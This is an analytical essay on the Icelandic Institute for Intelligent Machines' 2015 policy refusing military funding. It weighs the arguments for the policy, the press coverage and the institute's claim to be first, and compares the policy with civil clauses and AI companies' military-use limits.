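Thórisson also worried about who would face such weapons. Sharkey (2015), in *Icelandic research institute shuns autonomous weapons*, quoted him as saying that armies of robots were much more likely to attack people who could not defend themselves than to fight other robots. He referred to "evidence so far" but gave none. If he is right, better target recognition would do little to protect civilians from a government that intends to attack them, though it could still prevent mistakes by an army that tries to obey the law. Welsh and Thórisson were partly thinking of different users, and a laboratory that develops such a system may not be able to choose which of them gets it.

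### Taxpayers' money and national defence

Thórisson argued on economic grounds that governments should spend public money on civilian technology instead of weapons. He believed that civilian applications would bring "enormous immediate benefits" to society, while autonomous weapons were meant for killing people. He also told Allan that the state of industry, which IIIM exists to support, helps determine a country's economic health.

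This argument is about how governments should spend their budgets, and IIIM cannot move money from one budget to another. If it refuses a defence grant, the ministry will probably spend the money on other defence research, not on artificial limbs. Thórisson also left out protection from attack, the main benefit taxpayers expect from defence spending. A new weapon that deters an invasion could be worth more to them than most civilian inventions.

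This objection has become more prominent in Germany since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Altmann and colleagues report that in 2024 the German research ministry called for closer cooperation between civilian and military research, with financial incentives, and that a government advisory commission proposed ending their separation. In *Turning point?*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Rieck argues that a general ban on cooperation shows deep mistrust of the German armed forces, which are a constitutional body. He also thinks that civil clauses make universities less competitive and that academic freedom allows restrictions only in individual cases. But he does not think military research would solve the universities' lack of money.

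Altmann and colleagues answer that military research belongs in separate, secure facilities. Bringing it into civilian laboratories would increase secrecy, could exclude foreign researchers and might make the laboratories military targets. They give the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose founding convention rules out work for military requirements. Teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States, have worked there. They also reply that researchers lack academic freedom too if a shortage of money forces them to accept military work.

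The German critics have a strong case against a ban on all defence research, but a much weaker one against IIIM's policy. A democracy can maintain good defences while some of its laboratories stay civilian, if enough others are willing to do defence research. Academic freedom is also less of a concern at a small institute whose employees all supported the rule, though it could matter to people who join later. In reply, Altmann and colleagues explain how military work could damage open science, but they say much less about how a threatened country should get the technology it needs.

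### A country without an army

Thórisson's last argument was that Iceland has no standing army and "virtually no history of war in its 1100 years", so it was "only fitting" that an Icelandic research centre should have such a policy.

Iceland was a founding member of NATO in 1949 and relies on its allies for military defence, so its security depends partly on the research behind their weapons. A critic could say that IIIM enjoys this protection while refusing to contribute to it. IIIM could reply that NATO membership commits the state but does not oblige every research institute to work for the military. Many NATO members fund CERN, for example, which does no military work.

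The argument is also of little use in persuading others, which was one of IIIM's aims. A laboratory in France or the United States cannot appeal to its country's lack of an army. It would probably also give up more research money by adopting the policy, because Iceland had no army that could have funded IIIM.

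## The claim to be first, the press coverage and the uptake

A handful of articles covered the policy in its first four months, and most repeated IIIM's claim to be first without checking it. Most wordings of the claim are too broad, but a narrow version seems to be true. No other laboratory is known to have adopted such a policy because of IIIM.

### The press coverage

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wrote about the policy for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control on 2 September 2015, two days after the announcement. He called IIIM the first AI research and development group to reject technologies "intended for military operations", a phrase from the press release. He printed the policy in full, mentioned Clearpath's earlier pledge and hoped that others would follow IIIM. His headline, "shuns autonomous weapons", covers only a small part of what the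 policy forbids.

Sharkey was campaigning for a ban on these weapons. IIIM (2015) listed him as the first main speaker, directly before Thórisson, in the programme for its AI Festival on 23 October 2015.

John Wenz covered the policy for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, at about the same time as Sharkey. IIIM (2015) called his report "excellent" in a notice posted no later than 3 September and recommended the accompanying video. Motherboard probably gave the policy its largest audience, since the other outlets mainly served roboticists, arms-control campaigners or readers in Iceland.

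Adriana Hamacher's article for Robohub, a robotics news site, followed on 16 September. It took its main points and quotations from IIIM, but while the press release claimed a first for a research policy, Robohub called IIIM the first "R&D centre in the world" to repudiate military robotics. Hamacher added context, including that at least 87 countries were using military robots of some kind. Directly after describing the open letter that proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, she wrote that there were not yet even proposals for one, presumably meaning formal proposals by governments.

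Hamacher praised IIIM for rejecting "billions of dollars" of military contracts. That figure may describe the whole arms market, but IIIM cannot have given up that much. One billion dollars is more than 300 times the $3.1 million of state support that Allan reported for the institute. No public record shows anyone offering IIIM a military contract, so the policy may have cost it nothing in 2015.

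The Icelandic press paid more attention to AI in general than to the rule on funding. Paul Fontaine interviewed Thórisson for The Reykjavík Grapevine, an English-language paper, on 25 September and asked what had prompted an ethics policy "for intelligent machines". Thórisson replied that far more scientists want their work to benefit everyone than are content to see it abused. He later linked the policy to economic inequality, because those best placed to use automation could abuse the power it gives them. Neither of them mentioned military funding, the subject of the policy's most unusual rule.

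Allan's profile in the *Iceland Review* did report that rule, and called IIIM the "very first" group to take such a position. It is also the best source on how people reacted. Thórisson told Allan that those who had already thought about the issue were overwhelmingly positive, but that the rest of the field had given little feedback in the first few weeks. There had been some press coverage but "no deluge" of interview requests, which he found a bit surprising for something so new.

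### Testing the claim to be first

IIIM claimed to be first with varying confidence. On its website, IIIM (2015) announced "the first research policy" to repudiate the development of military technologies, but when introducing the newsletter it called the policy one of the first, "if not the first". In the newsletter, IIIM (2015) wrote that no other research laboratory had started such a policy "as far as we know", but Thórisson, in his editorial, called IIIM the first AI laboratory to adopt one, without that caveat.

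The broadest wording is wrong by several decades. Scientific bodies, universities and companies had made related commitments before August 2015:

| Year | Who | Commitment | Main difference from IIIM's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 and 1967 | Science Council of Japan | Scientists should not do research for war or military purposes | A national body's statement, with no power to bind laboratories |
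| 1954 | CERN | No work for military requirements | Covers particle physics |
| 1986 | University of Bremen | No research with military aims; members should refuse funds that could serve armament | Covers a whole university |
| 2014 | DeepMind | No military or intelligence use of its technology | A condition of its sale to Google, not a rule on funding |
| 2014 | Clearpath | No weaponised robots that act without a human decision | The company kept its military clients |

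IIIM knew about Japan's stance against military research in universities, which it praised in the newsletter as "a shining example" a few paragraphs before claiming to be first. The two passages are compatible only if "such a policy" means the policy of a single laboratory. Robohub's claim that IIIM was the first R&D centre in the world to adopt such a policy is wrong, because CERN, also a research centre, had ruled out military work more than sixty years earlier.

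Bremen makes the claim about AI harder to defend. The university had AI research groups well before 2015, and its 1986 resolution against military research and funding applied to them as it did to every other department. IIIM can still say that it wrote its own rule as an AI institute, rather than coming under one made for a whole university.

Japan's restrictions had also affected AI and robotics directly. In 2012, robotics researchers at the University of Tokyo wanted to enter a competition run by DARPA. The university did not accept military funding, so they left and founded a company, Schaft, which took DARPA's money. Google bought Schaft the following year. The laboratory lost its researchers because of the university's refusal, but the research continued.

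When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to set up an internal ethics board, as Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control pointed out in the article listed by Stanford CIS. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said in a January 2015 interview that the two companies had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. DeepMind had therefore rejected military applications at least a year and a half before IIIM's announcement. But its condition was part of a private sale and did not require the laboratory to examine its partners' funding.

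Individual researchers had refused to support military research much earlier. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, declined in 1947 to give a missile researcher a copy of one of his wartime papers, and published his letter of refusal in The Atlantic Monthly as *A Scientist Rebels*. Benjamin Kuipers, an American AI researcher, explained his refusal in the essay *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?* In 1978 he had just finished a doctorate on how people find their way around, and the only agency interested in funding more of this work wanted it for cruise missiles, so he moved to medical AI. He made the same choice about money as IIIM 37 years earlier, but only for his own research.

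The narrowest version of the claim is that IIIM was the first independent AI research institute to publish its own policy refusing all military funding and restricting its choice of partners. No earlier example is known, but even this version needs IIIM's qualifier "as far as we know", because a small laboratory could have had a similar rule without announcing it. The 5-15 rule, a numerical limit on partners' military projects, may be the most original part of the policy, since none of the commitments in the table has anything like it.

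### Attempts to persuade others

IIIM tried to spread the policy. In his talk at the October festival, which IIIM's *Why an AI Lab Needs an Ethics Policy* summarises, Thórisson argued that other AI laboratories should adopt the policy or "a similar alternative". No institute is publicly known to have done so and credited IIIM. In the current version of the policy, IIIM writes that it "may still hold a unique place in the world". IIIM presents this as a distinction, but it is also a sign of limited success for a policy meant to motivate others.

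In March 2016, when the Icelandic parliament, Althingi, was considering a proposal to support an international ban on autonomous weapons, the institute wrote to offer its help (IIIM, 2016). It suggested that it could help define which kinds of automation the ban should cover and study how inspections might work. The university's AI laboratory, CADIA, sent its own letter of support.

After parliament passed the resolution, Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a member who later became prime minister, asked how the government had followed it up. The foreign minister's answer, Althingi's *Svar utanríkisráðherra við fyrirspurn frá Katrínu Jakobsdóttur um eftirfylgni við þingsályktun*, referred to the expert talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. IIIM's letter may have helped the resolution, but it cannot have started it, because the proposal was already before parliament. The resolution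 was about banning weapons and did not require any laboratory to refuse military money.

A refusal to collaborate did produce a quick result in South Korea two years later. Fortune (2018) covered a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university that had opened an AI laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than fifty researchers said they would not work with KAIST until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president gave that assurance, and the researchers ended the boycott within days.

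Toby Walsh, who had announced the 2015 open letter, organised the boycott. It resembled IIIM's rule on partners, but there is no sign that IIIM's policy inspired it. In the boycott, many researchers put pressure on one university, which could meet their demand at once. IIIM acts alone, and a partner that fails the 5-15 rule may have to wait years before its share of military projects falls far enough.

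### The policy in research on AI ethics

Researchers who study AI ethics noticed the policy within a year. In *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes*, presented at a workshop in New York in July 2016, Boddington (2016) used it to illustrate how a well-meant code can exclude people with few resources. She argued that researchers who cannot find funding other than military money may be unable to collaborate with IIIM, even on beneficial work. She also noted the policy's political language, such as its praise for Edward Snowden, but said she was not judging whether IIIM's position was right.

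She wrote that civilian partners may get no more than 15% of their funding from the military, but the limit applies to the share of their projects that the military funds. Her objection is therefore stronger for small groups, which a single modest military grant can disqualify, and weaker for groups that get their military money through one large grant.

The policy's most prominent appearance is in Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), a review that compares the principles in 84 AI ethics documents from companies, governments and other organisations. IIIM's policy is the only one from Iceland and the fourth-oldest of those with a date, after documents from Britain in 2011, France in 2014 and an American non-profit in March 2015. It is the earliest of the nine that the review attributes to academic and research institutions.

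This gives IIIM a different and fairly good claim to have been early. According to the review, 88% of the documents came out after 2016, so IIIM published its policy before most organisations had written anything comparable about AI. The ranking has limits. The search covered only five languages, none of them Japanese or Icelandic, and left out documents that did not deal with AI or a closely related technology, so it would have missed Bremen's civil clause.

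In their review, Jobin and colleagues cite the policy in three places, for its rule against bodily harm, its aim of benefiting humanity, and its aim of advancing scientific understanding. All three come from clause 1 or the opening of clause 2, the least unusual parts of the text. The review does not mention the refusal of military money or the restriction on partners.

The review's method largely explains why the policy's refusal of military funding is hard to see in it. Two researchers sorted passages into eleven ethical principles, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, and the review reports mainly on those. The refusal does not fit easily into any of them. The wider coding scheme did have categories for military users, arms races and funding, but the review barely covers them. A reader who knew the policy only from the review would probably take it for another general promise to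 do good and avoid harm.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and left IIIM's out. He does not explain the omission, but it is consistent with his criteria. He wanted texts that had proved relevant to the international debate and that covered AI ethics broadly rather than focusing on particular aspects. IIIM's subject was also uncommon among the guidelines he included. Only seven of the 21 dealt explicitly with dual use, the military or an AI arms race, compared with 17 that dealt with privacy.

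Hagendorff's main criticism was that such guidelines seldom change what people do, because breaking them has no consequences. This applies only partly to IIIM. Its policy has no penalties either, but anyone who can see the institute's accounts can check a rule against taking certain money more easily than a promise to be fair or transparent.

### Civil clauses in Japan and Germany

Many more institutions have restricted military research through civil clauses, an older tradition, than through policies like IIIM's. In Japan, that tradition is based on statements by the Science Council, which reflected scientists' regret over their part in the Second World War. The council renewed its position in 1967, after it emerged that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. The statements are not law, and each university decides how to apply them.

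The Japanese defence ministry began offering research grants to universities in 2015, the year of IIIM's policy. The Science Council responded in 2017 by reaffirming both earlier statements and warning that such grants could let the government interfere in research. It asked universities to review proposals for military-related work, but could not forbid them to apply. IIIM had already complained in its newsletter that Japan was relaxing its constraints.

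In Germany the number of universities with a civil clause rose from 12 in 2009 to more than 70. Most of these clauses have no connection with IIIM. The growth began six years before IIIM's announcement and had domestic causes. One was a dispute in Karlsruhe, where a university without a civil clause was merging with a national research centre that had one. Students and peace groups then campaigned for clauses at other universities.

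The legal force of German universities' civil clauses varies. Some are part of a university's charter, while others are resolutions or general statements of purpose. The German constitution protects academic freedom, so lawyers disagree about whether a university can use its clause to stop a professor from accepting a particular project. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia put a civil clause into its higher education law in 2014 and removed it in 2019.

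Bavaria prohibited civil clauses at its public universities in 2024. The law also lets the state require these universities to work with the armed forces when this is necessary for national security. A state can therefore overrule a public university's clause more easily than it could overrule the policy of a small independent institute like IIIM, whose board wrote its own.

Changes to European funding could affect IIIM more directly, because it has received money from the European Union. Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme, is for civilian applications. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed that its successor, due to start in 2028, should also support dual-use research. If a future call for proposals included defence among its aims, IIIM would have to decide whether the money counted as military funding.

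### AI companies and military use

The largest AI companies have mostly loosened their limits on military work since IIIM adopted its policy. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use from its usage policies in January 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers permit "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, while OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar safeguards. All these limits concern how a military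 customer may use a product, whereas IIIM's policy would have ruled out a defence contract like Anthropic's altogether.
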